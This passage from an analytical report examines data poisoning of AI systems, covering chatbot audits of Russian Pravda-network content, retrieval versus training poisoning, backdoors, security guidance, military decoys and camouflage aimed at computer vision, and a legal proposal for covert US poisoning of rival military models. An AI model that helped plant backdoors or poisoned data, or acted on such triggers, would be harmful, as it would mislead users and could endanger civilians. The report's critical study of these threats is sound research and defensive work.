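Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using a Pravda link to back up the claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the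 chatbots' safeguards.

They attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations came from narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's set and 20 from questions the team had matched to stories found only on Pravda sites, such as stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. A chatbot that searches the web for such a story may find only Pravda sites. None of the citations came from the three questions about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked.

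GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, only on questions of this kind. Both repeated a false or contested claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, counting those that named the Russian source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as fact in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third. A third study, by the British think tank Demos, covered 3,000 answers from five models about the claims of one Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, and 52 per cent refuted them outright, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

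Much of the difference between 5 and 70 per cent therefore comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as repetition. None of these figures estimates how often ordinary users get a false answer, because nobody knows how often users ask about such obscure topics.

### Why a false answer doesn't prove poisoned training

A chatbot with a search function draws on its parameters, which were fixed in training, and on documents it retrieves when a user asks a question. Someone who plants a false page can poison either source. A single page can poison retrieval if the search returns it for a relevant question, and this leaves the model unchanged. To poison training, the page has to survive curation and then change the parameters enough to affect later answers.

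One of GDI's questions concerned a false report by Russian state media in July 2026 that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral answered at least once that the village had fallen. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. A claim this recent almost certainly reached both models through a web search, since developers finish collecting training data well before they release a model. Mistral's answer also changed over eight attempts, and in one it found no evidence of any capture. Such variation can come from different search results or from chatbots' built-in randomness, and it doesn't suggest an answer firmly fixed by training.

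Chatbots can also give false answers without any planted page, because language models sometimes invent facts and may accept a false statement that the question assumes. Alyukov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the chatbots in their study invented the false statements, because several made the same ones and none made up web addresses, but they didn't test this.

Alyukov and colleagues' main argument against grooming is that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all sorts of questions, while they found them only on obscure ones. This argument is weaker than it looks, because planted training data would also matter most on topics with little other training data. The link in the answer is better evidence for retrieval, since it shows that the system fetched or at least listed a page. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, because a propagandist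 can publish on topics nobody else has covered. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt it here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind whether or not Western media cover the subject.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of retrieved documents from that of training by keeping the model fixed and changing only the documents it received when answering questions about disputed territories. When the system retrieved articles from one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so addressed to foreigners.

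A developer can block a site from search results at once, but removing content from a model's parameters may take a new training run. GDI tried blocking 191 sites for Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking fails. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the search.

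### When the training set is secret

FineWeb is a public dataset, so researchers can count the pages it contains from a given source. Li and colleagues searched it for state media and found 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian outlets, including repeated captures of the same article. The search for Nepenthes found one page. State media pages can get into a dataset without any trick because they look like ordinary news, which they partly are. Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on intent, and most of these outlets were publishing for human readers long before anyone trained chatbots on their pages.

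State media made up only 0.19 per cent of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but the proportion of those pages from outlets whose governments control what they publish had risen from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters had begun to block crawlers. Such withdrawals leave a larger share to publishers who want their material copied. State media can have a large share in languages with little text online. They provide 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion, and more than half of those state-media pages come from controlled outlets.

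Articles from the Pravda network have reached web crawls, the stage before curation. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It is unknown how many of these ended up in a commercial training set. At least one developer has removed the network's domains from its training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes. This is an easy way to block known addresses, but it wouldn't catch the same text on other sites. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, but a link doesn't add the article's text to a dataset.

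DFRLab also looked for traces of such content in a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not do the same with RRN, a site belonging to a Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

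DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, but its tests can't support this for the Pravda network. The Llama model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. A word-for-word match is strong evidence that a model trained on some copy of a text, but it doesn't show which copy or whether the text affects answers on other subjects. A failed match proves little, because a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it word for word.

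The most thorough attempt to reason about closed models is by Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They assembled several kinds of indirect evidence:

- In CulturaX, a public dataset, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. The rate rose as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.
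- Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text.
- The team trained an open model, Llama 2, further on 6,400 of the documents. When asked in Chinese, it then gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons with the original model.
- Human judges found commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3 per cent of comparisons.

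Only the third of these tests changed the training data and measured the result, and it used an older open model. The last test's result could also reflect other Chinese text written under censorship, or differences in how developers train a chatbot in each language. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* that no single study of theirs could prove the claim. Together, the tests make it likely that state-controlled text affects commercial models. They don't show how large the effect is, and they concern the ordinary output of a whole media system, which is far larger than anything an outsider could plant in comment sections or on a few websites.

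A backdoor would be even harder to find from outside. All the chatbot audits used plain questions, which are unlikely to contain a trigger, so their results can't rule out a backdoor.

Secrecy also hinders whoever plants the content. The Pravda network's operators can question a chatbot as easily as NewsGuard can, but the answers mostly reflect what a search returned that day, so the operators can't tell whether their pages in Common Crawl changed a model or whether a filter discarded them all. An army that repainted its trucks would know even less about the effect, because it can't question the enemy's model.

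## Military use of scraped data and the official guidance on it

Some military systems depend on web data, so the civilian evidence applies to them directly. Their developers train on public pictures, start from models that other people trained on web data, or use software that reads news and social media. But armed forces publish little about the data behind the systems they use, and many of the named examples come from research projects or sales pitches.

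### Public pictures and borrowed models

TNO collected the pictures for its vehicle experiment from public sources. Anyone who posts photographs of tanks could end up supplying such a collection, and would control every pixel of those photographs, as artists do with the images they post. TNO's collection was for research, though, and it is not publicly known how many web pictures armies use to train the detectors they deploy.

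The xView team used open databases only for the coordinates of ports, airfields and similar places. Deleting an airfield from such a database could have made the team less likely to look there, but it could not have changed the satellite images.

TNO also started with two detectors that others had trained on pictures of everyday objects. Developers often do this because a model that already recognises wheels and windows needs fewer military pictures. A backdoor in the pretrained model might survive the extra training, but TNO poisoned only its own pictures and did not test this. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, which would bring a poisoned model into classified work, but names no agency or system that has done so.

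*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) mentions a proposal to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. Image generators learn from scraped pictures, so this would bring in web data indirectly. If someone had poisoned the generator, a small, consistent error in the shape of a turret could pass unnoticed into the military model, although anyone checking the pictures would notice if it drew buses instead of tanks.

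### Commercial language models and open-source intelligence

In December 2025, the US defence department announced GenAI.mil, a service that gives its staff access to commercial language models, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. Google does not disclose which web pages it trains Gemini on, so outsiders cannot tell how much planted text got past its filters. Military users depend on those filters as much as civilian users do.

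According to Khlaaf and colleagues, AI companies also fine-tune their commercial models on military data for armed forces. This adds military knowledge but doesn't replace what the model learned from the web. They conclude that military systems may need to be completely separate from commercial models.

The Pentagon announced in March 2026 that it was exploring training models on classified data. In a July opinion piece for Breaking Defense, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, Mark Ginsberg objects that this covers only models built for the government, while defence analysts also use other models. He also claims that only a full retraining can remove planted material from a model. The experiments do not support this claim, since a little further training greatly weakened both the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo and the bias that Graf and colleagues planted. Ginsberg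 acknowledges that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

Analysts also compile open-source intelligence from public material such as news reports and social media posts. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a platform, advertised by the defence contractor Primer Technologies, that reads such material and writes targeting reports automatically. A false page could mislead such a system on the day it appeared, because the system could retrieve the page without being trained on it. Studies of the Pravda network suggest that this would work best for obscure events that few reliable sources cover, such as the movements of a single army unit. However, the advertisement does not show that any army relies on these reports, and a careful analyst would check them against other intelligence.

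### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine trains models mainly on footage from its own forces, so an outsider can't add a file to the collection simply by publishing it. In March 2026, the government decided to let companies and allies train models on this footage. *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that an earlier service, the Dataroom, let Ukrainian companies train and test their software on military data with the help of the US firm Palantir.

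The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine opened its new platform, Avengers Labs, to Ukrainian companies in August. Its *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that the dataset contained 5 million frames by then. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow and manage the battle, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A detector trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms, so it is hard to judge how good the detector is.

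Other models trained on these frames guide weapons. Some steer a drone through the last stage of an attack after an operator has picked the target, and others search an area and find a target without help. With the second kind, a planted error could affect an attack before any analyst had a chance to notice it.

Allies have since joined Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology. In September, Livingstone reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) that Britain was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Denmark signed an access agreement in November, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

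Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and releases it after a delay, and the companies cannot download it. The owners and managers of Ukrainian applicants must have no Russian ties. These rules protect soldiers and make it harder for a spy to copy or alter the frames, but they don't affect what Russian troops let the cameras record. They may also make staged scenes harder to find, because partners train their models without direct access to the dataset. If that means they cannot look at the frames, they have to trust Ukraine's checks, and any mistake those checks missed could pass into British and Danish models as well. In its announcements, the ministry doesn't explain how it checks labels or deals with decoys.

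Russian troops know more about this collector than the depot's owner knows about a satellite service, because the ministry has made public where most of the footage comes from and which kinds of target it covers. The troops still can't tell which frames the annotators will choose. Most footage probably never becomes training data, since the ministry's figure of tens of thousands of flights is lower than the number of video streams its detector now handles in a month.

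Ukraine's own army may be in the same position. Russia's defence ministry has announced a platform that gives drone developers combat data for training, and more than 40 organisations have joined, according to the state-run outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026).

Footage of the war also comes from a private company, Enabled Intelligence, which has the NGA labelling contract. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the company offers NATO and Ukrainian users a dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone video. With any such collection, it matters whether the video comes straight from the unit that recorded it or from the web, because anyone who posts a video can edit it first. Ukraine's military intelligence service, for example, posts videos of its attacks on Telegram.

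### The 2025 guidance on web data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, the US government's term for its most sensitive networks.

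The guidance treats three kinds of web data separately. It uses the term "curated" for index datasets such as LAION's, even if nobody has looked at most of the pictures.

| Kind of data | Weakness | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Curated (LAION-2B, COYO-700M) | Split-view poisoning | Publish a hash of every file and discard downloads that don't match |
| Collected (Wikipedia) | Frontrunning poisoning | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified; copy pages in random order or freeze them for review |
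| Crawled (pages from across the web) | No moderators and no trusted original | Trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites |

The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it until there is a way to establish which data to trust. They also admit that filtering at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor" for which they can't yet prescribe exact methods, so even a well-funded organisation has no standard to meet.

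Most of this advice, and all the figures, come from Carlini and colleagues, but the guidance changes what the figures mean. It gives the price of an effective attack as $60 in some cases and about $1,000 in many others. Carlini and colleagues gave $60 as the yearly price of controlling 0.01 per cent of a dataset, and whether that is enough depends on the attacker's aim. The guidance also states that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia. In the original work, 6.5 per cent was a minimum, and it applied only to someone who edited every article at the best moment. A reader of the guidance would underestimate the price of a serious attack and get an unrealistic idea of how much of Wikipedia one person could change.

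The ban on unchecked crawled data is also hard to reconcile with the use of commercial language models, which learn from such data. For models from outside suppliers, the NSA recommends asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer could honestly certify this about poisoned data if nobody had discovered the poison yet. Poison Fountain's faulty code, for instance, passed a published set of filters almost as often as ordinary code did.

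Later experiments have cast doubt on another recommendation in the guidance, which is to add more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned samples. Five months after the guidance came out, Souly and colleagues reported that extra clean text had hardly weakened their backdoor. Extra clean data may still help when it covers the same subject as the poison, as it did against Nightshade. For a backdoor, that would mean adding clean examples that contain the trigger, which the defender usually doesn't know.

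### Authentic pictures of a staged scene

The guidance's main protections are hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. Suppose the depot's owner paints the truck roofs and an enemy satellite photographs them. The satellite's operator can sign the picture on arrival, store its hash and log every step on the way to the training set. All the checks will pass, because the owner painted the roofs before the picture was taken and nobody has altered the file since.

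The guidance never discusses a scene that someone has arranged for a camera, but two parts of it are relevant. It recommends content credentials, which are secure records of a media file's origin and edits, but warns that they can't establish whether the content is "true". It also lists inaccurate information as a form of poisoning and recommends comparing sources and checking facts. An intelligence service could apply this advice by comparing the satellite picture with a radar image or a report from someone near the depot.

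The guidance's advice to prefer authoritative sources gives little protection here, because an army's own satellite is about as authoritative a source as it has. The guidance also recommends software that removes statistically unusual samples before training. This might catch the painted roofs, but unusual scenes are often what reconnaissance is meant to find, and deleting them could make the model worse. An organisation could therefore follow every recommendation and still train on thousands of authentic but misleading pictures. This omission is understandable in guidance about computer security, since judging whether an enemy has staged a scene is traditionally a job for intelligence analysts.

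### The Israeli memorandum on military exposure

Hershkovitz considers military systems more directly in a memorandum dated April 2026 and published in July. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research arm supported the project behind it. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and offers four "real-world" cases as evidence, none of them military.

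Two of the four cases were research. In one, Carlini and colleagues edited no Wikipedia articles and sent no altered pictures to anyone downloading a dataset. The other was a 2018 experiment on models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The researchers added specially computed samples to the training data, which changed the predicted dose for 75 per cent of patients, by an average of 93 per cent. Hershkovitz describes this study as a research demonstration but still lists it among the real cases.

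The other two cases happened outside a laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within 16 hours of its launch. Tay was designed to learn from conversations, but Microsoft never disclosed which weakness the users had exploited, so it isn't clear how much their messages changed the model. The memorandum states that the last case, the Pravda network, "successfully poisons AI training data", but the only evidence it gives is links and altered passages on Wikipedia, and chatbots' failure to warn users. This shows that propagandists planted material where developers might collect it, but not that a model learned from it.

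The military chapter consists mainly of scenarios. In one, poisoned detectors miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for targets. In another, a poisoned satellite classifier affects assessments for months because neither human observers nor other sensors can check its output. That limitation may apply to some objects in orbit, but the claim is too strong for images of the ground. The xView team checked its images by eye, and an army can often photograph a place again with a different sensor.

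Hershkovitz cites an experiment with a sticker on a stop sign as an example of latent poisoning with a physical trigger. The experiment actually demonstrates evasion, because the researchers had not tampered with the training data. It supports the claim that marks on real objects can fool a model, but it gives no reason to think that an army could teach an enemy's model to respond to them.

The NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as conditions change, and that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This is a sensible first guess about accidents and crude attacks, but a patient attacker could exploit it. In Hershkovitz's military logistics scenario, poisoned forecasts waste supplies and disrupt maintenance so gradually that staff blame drift. A backdoor may cause no visible change until its trigger appears.

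Hershkovitz also argues that suspicion alone could do damage, because commanders who doubt their AI tools may delay decisions or stop using the tools. An army could benefit from this even if its painted roofs had no effect on the enemy's model, provided the enemy believed they might. The memorandum gives no example of a commander reacting this way. It recommends war games in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI results, which would be one way to test whether doubt has this effect.

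## Decoys, timed concealment and proposals to mislead enemy training data

Armies misled enemy reconnaissance long before anyone trained models on it. Most of their deceptions targeted people, and more recent ones have also targeted weapons and models already in service. An army that wanted to put misleading scenes into an enemy's training data would use much the same methods, so earlier deceptions give some idea of how well it could time a scene, how much the scene would cost and how the enemy might discover the deception.

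### India's nuclear test preparations in 1998

In late 1995, American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test in satellite pictures of Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador protested and showed Indian officials some of the pictures, as Clark recounts in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (2021). India suspended the test, but its officials now knew which details had given them away. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998), Best writes only that the protest may have revealed what American intelligence could see.

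When India's new government decided to test nuclear weapons in 1998, crews at Pokhran worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore army fatigues to look like the soldiers who maintained the range. Diamond's *India able to evade satellites* (1998) reports that an Indian physicist said crews only had to work when the satellites were elsewhere, and that the CIA's director told Congress India had also picked the sandstorm season.

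A week after the first tests, Thomson (1998) checked whether such timing was possible in *India evaded sypsats?*. Thomson used orbits listed on public websites to calculate when five American satellites, three with optical and infrared cameras and two with radar, had passed over Pokhran. These are the results for 11 May, the day of the first tests, converted to Indian time.

| Indian time | Event |
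|---|---|
| 09:55 | Camera satellite passes |
| 10:27 | Radar satellite passes |
| 10:34 | Camera satellite passes |
| 11:33 | Camera satellite passes |
| 12:12 | Camera satellite passes |
| 13:51 | Camera satellite passes |
| 15:44 | India explodes the devices |
| 18:15 | Radar satellite passes |

The explosions came well inside a gap of more than four hours, but this is weak evidence that anyone timed them to avoid the satellites. Gaps of three hours or more took up almost half of the five and a half days in Thomson's table, so a test at a random time had nearly an even chance of falling in one. The night work fits the satellite schedule better. Every night, a long gap began between about 2 and 5 a.m. and lasted until 9 or 10 a.m., which gave crews time to put everything back before the next picture. Darkness alone would not have protected them, because several satellites passed earlier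 in the night and radar works in the dark.

Thomson also wondered whether satellites missing from the public lists had filled the gaps. Anyone who relies on published orbits runs that risk.

The concealment nearly failed on the last morning. A satellite photographed clear signs of the test about six hours beforehand, which fits the 09:55 pass in the table. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* reports that no analyst responsible for India's nuclear programme was on duty, because earlier pictures had looked routine. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who investigated the failure, said at a press conference that only one analyst was regularly responsible for watching for tests, and that the agencies collected far more pictures than anyone looked at (CIA, 1998). He said that when ten analysts later spent about five days on the material, they could begin to piece together signs that something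 was happening. Jeremiah attributed the surprise about equally to Indian secrecy and American shortcomings.

India therefore misled people, and no model was involved. Software that checked every picture might have provided a warning in time, but only if its developers had trained it to detect signs that India had not learned to hide.

Clark adds that India drew the satellites away from Pokhran by moving extra equipment to a site on the other side of the country. India was preparing to test a minor anti-aircraft missile there, and the extra equipment made the preparations look like those for a ballistic missile. If this worked, India influenced which places the collector photographed as well as what the pictures showed. But Jeremiah gave the story little credence when a reporter asked about it in 1998.

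### More satellites and shorter gaps

A crew at Pokhran would have much less time today. Vantor, a commercial operator, advertises that its ten satellites can photograph the same place 15 times a day, which would be once every 96 minutes if the passes were evenly spaced. The real gaps are less regular, as they were in 1998. Ordinary cameras also need daylight and clear skies, but Vantor sells radar images from a partner's satellites to cover nights and bad weather.

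Governments have added satellites too. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, has launched more than 200 in the past few years. In *Vigilance Without Delay*, its deputy head, Adkins (2026), said the new network made more than 400,000 collections in 2025 and that these also help the agency "optimize the use of machine learning algorithms". The NRO doesn't publish how often it photographs a given place, and in August it quoted Adkins as calling its capability considerable but "not infinite" (NRO, 2026).

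Shorter gaps between satellite passes make hiding harder, but they help an army that wants to poison training data, because every extra pass over the depot adds pictures of the painted roofs to the enemy's archive. The army also needs less precise timing than someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, because the paint can stay on for months. However, more passes also make it more likely that a satellite will photograph soldiers painting the roofs, and an analyst who sees one such picture could discount all the later ones.

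### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav troops built fake tanks from black logs on old lorry wheels. According to The Independent, they also built a fake bridge of plastic sheeting 300 metres from a real one, and NATO "destroyed" the fake many times. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) quotes an unnamed Yugoslav official as saying that crews fired their missiles, moved the launchers away and left mock-ups behind. The crews had worked out that NATO needed at least 12 hours to find a launcher in reconnaissance pictures and bomb it, so they moved their equipment every 12 hours.

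These decoys misled human image analysts and pilots. Phil Haun, who flew attack aircraft in the campaign, explains in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) that pilots flew above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire and found it hard to tell a decoy from a vehicle at that height. They often bombed whatever they found, because bombs were plentiful and targets were scarce. A target that disappeared when hit had probably been a decoy.

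Sources disagree on how many bombs the decoys drew. NATO's official assessment counted 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, or about 2 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), whose author had advised the US Air Force on the campaign. The Independent, describing an earlier study that NATO never published, reported that fake tanks took many more hits than real ones. NATO confirmed a strike only if a second source supported the pilot's report. About half the reports failed that test, and some of those bombs may have hit decoys, so the official figure may be too low.

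Yugoslav troops also tried to mislead the weapons themselves. After examining an unexploded American cruise missile, they concluded it steered partly by heat. They burned tyres beside bridges and painted coloured rectangles on the bridge roads, which would warm by different amounts in the sun. Fisk's source offered no evidence that any missile missed as a result.

Because the decoys came to light so late, anyone who had labelled a picture of a log tank before the attack would have got it wrong, and the error would have stayed in the training set unless someone corrected it. Haun's own experience shows how long such an error can last, even when nobody intended to deceive. In May 1999, he followed tank tracks to a barn and joined other aircraft in bombing it. He counted the attack as a success until 2010, when he visited the farm and learned that the tanks had left the day before. The bombs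 had destroyed a tractor, a car and the farmer's sheep.

Both sides have used decoys in Ukraine since 2022, Ukraine more than Russia, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). The article doesn't give their cost or the number of attacks they drew, and none of these accounts of Kosovo gives a price either. Logs, old wheels and plastic sheeting were presumably cheap compared with a guided bomb.

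A decoy that has to convince software and several kinds of sensor may cost more. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 fighter would be a waste of money because an enemy's algorithms would dismiss it at once. He wanted decoys that also copied an aircraft's signature, such as its heat or radar reflections, and the normal activity around it. Such a decoy would cost far more than the inflatable alone, since soldiers would have to service and move it as if it were a real aircraft.

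### Tyres on Russian aircraft

In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed car or lorry tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. A year later, tyres also appeared on bombers at the Olenya base in the Arctic, up to 20 on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024). The Russians also painted outlines of aircraft on the tarmac at several bases.

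Some observers thought the tyres were there to absorb explosions, but The War Zone argued that they were meant to confuse missiles that recognise targets by image matching. Such a missile compares the thermal image from its sensor with stored images of possible targets, and a layer of tyres changes an aircraft's outline and heat signature. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as a "classic unclassified example" of how to trick image recognition. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

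The War Zone treats Moore's remark as confirmation of its theory, but she was speaking about computer vision models in general, and she reported no test results or missiles that had missed their targets. An earlier War Zone article, *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, described the tyres as a cheap improvisation of unknown effectiveness, and her comments add little to that. If the tyres do work, they mislead a weapon or model in use, which is evasion and not data poisoning. A missile that only compares pictures may not contain a trained model.

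Moore was more interested in how quickly an army could respond. She wanted the people who use a model to be able to label pictures of the altered aircraft themselves and have the model retrained. She warned that if this took six months, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day and make the work useless.

A similar contest began in June 2026, when Russian troops painted vivid stripes on vehicles to confuse Ukrainian drones. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Todd Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory at UT Austin, reports his comment that the striped vehicles no longer looked like the pictures used to train the drones' software. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrained the software on thousands of new pictures.

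Such tricks could turn into poisoning when the enemy retrains its model. Once stripes or tyres appear, the enemy has a strong reason to collect pictures of them quickly, and the observed party decides what those pictures show. If tyres appeared mostly on worthless old aircraft, for example, a retrained model might learn to associate tyres with low-value targets. This is speculation. Neither Moore nor Humphreys suggests that Russia has tried it, and careful annotators might notice the pattern. But an enemy rushing to retrain has less time to check its data, and the observed party can predict what the enemy will collect far better than in peacetime.

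### Chinese writing on countering AI

Chinese military writers group deception of people, sensors and models under the name "counter-AI warfare". In November 2025, Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* described their plans for three kinds of attack, on data, algorithms and computing power.

The attacks on data include adding junk or corrupted examples to an enemy's information. They also include coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and devices that imitate the vibration of another vehicle's engine. Chinese companies already sell some of this equipment. One advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, which would answer at least part of Allvin's objection to inflatables.

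Defense One's summary doesn't make clear how much of this is aimed at training. Junk data can overload or mislead a trained model without changing it, and a disguised vehicle mainly affects whoever is observing it at the time. But a 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists "backdoor insertion" and data pollution as techniques, so the researchers have at least considered attacks on training. Defense One doesn't report that they explained how to get poisoned examples into an enemy's dataset.

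The article's only result comes from an exercise in the Gobi Desert. The defenders set out decoy guns and equipment that imitated the signals of real units. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting system identified the decoys as real targets, and the attackers revealed their own positions by firing at them. The defenders then destroyed more than half of the attackers' firing units. If the account is accurate, the decoys misled both people and a deployed model. However, the explanation comes from the commander who planned the trap, and an exercise between two parts of the same army is an easier test than a war.

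Chinese planners worry about the same weaknesses on their own side. Recent guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data. The official military newspaper calls for commanders to practise with deceptive scenarios so that they learn when to overrule their software, much as Hershkovitz recommends for Israel.

### The case for covert American poisoning

American officers have written about both protecting their own training data and corrupting an enemy's. In January 2022, the U.S. Naval Institute published an article advising the armed forces to conceal how they collect training data, because an enemy who knows the source can corrupt the data there. The article also recommends using separate datasets for separate weapons, so that one poisoned dataset can't affect them all. It acknowledges that this would be expensive. Concealing the source is difficult when the data comes from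 reconnaissance, because armies expect to be photographed.

Aaron Conti's article for the Lieber Institute proposes that the United States secretly poison the models of rivals such as China and Russia, even in peacetime. Enemy drones might then fail to identify American vehicles correctly.

Conti bases the legal argument on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers national defence. It defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad, including military ones, without acknowledging American involvement. The president must formally approve such an operation, and Congress must be notified. Conti reasons that poisoning a foreign military model fits this definition. An intelligence agency could lead the operation with military support, as in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. That raid is a precedent for how agencies can share an operation, but it has little bearing on whether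 poisoning a model is lawful. Conti also relies on a Pentagon intelligence manual, but acknowledges that it names no specific cyber techniques, so applying it to poisoning requires interpretation.

Conti does not claim that the law of armed conflict binds such operations in peacetime, but uses three of its principles as a guide:

- Distinction: the operation should affect only models that serve military purposes.
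- Proportionality: the expected harm to civilians should not be excessive, so a trigger should work only in clearly defined military situations.
- Necessity: the operation should bring a concrete military advantage. Here Conti says that poisoning "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification", not that it would ensure it.

Proportionality is the hardest of these to satisfy. An attacker who can't test the enemy's model has no way to check that a trigger works only where intended. If the model selects targets, stray errors like those TNO's detectors made on unpatched vehicles could get civilian drivers killed.

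Conti raises several objections to the plan himself. Enemies could retaliate in kind, and the United States would be an easy target because it relies heavily on open, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned weapon killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. Better checks on training data could defeat the attack, and a poisoning campaign could weaken trust in AI everywhere. Conti answers that national security justifies the risk if the operation is lawful, disciplined and closely supervised. Like Hershkovitz, he expects mistrust alone to make an enemy hesitate.

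That answer doesn't fully address the danger to civilians. Conti expects that some enemies would keep using a corrupted system as long as it still caused destruction. These enemies would be the least likely to withdraw a weapon that had begun to hit the wrong people, and supervising the operation would not give the United States control over that weapon.

The plan relies on insiders and computer intrusion, and includes camouflage and decoys only as additions that might make a poisoned model more likely to err. Conti does not discuss whether an army that only repaints its own trucks and lets the enemy photograph them would need any of this legal authority.

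None of these writers gives a confirmed case of a military model that learned something false from what its sensors recorded. The Naval Institute article lists "real-world examples" of data poisoning, including a turtle that Google's software mistook for a rifle and a Tesla that researchers steered towards oncoming traffic, but in both cases the researchers fooled a model that had already been trained. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attacker would want the enemy to keep trusting the model, and an army that discovered the poisoning would have little reason to announce it.

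## Which findings on access and cost apply to military collection

No military case has been confirmed, so any estimate of what it would take to poison reconnaissance data has to start from the web, where researchers have measured both access and cost. Carlini and colleagues wrote that their two attacks "guarantee" that altered content will appear in a dataset. They could say this because they had a public list of what users would download and, for Wikipedia, a timetable of snapshots. Someone trying to disguise a military depot has neither, and can't know which satellite photographs of it anyone will keep for training.

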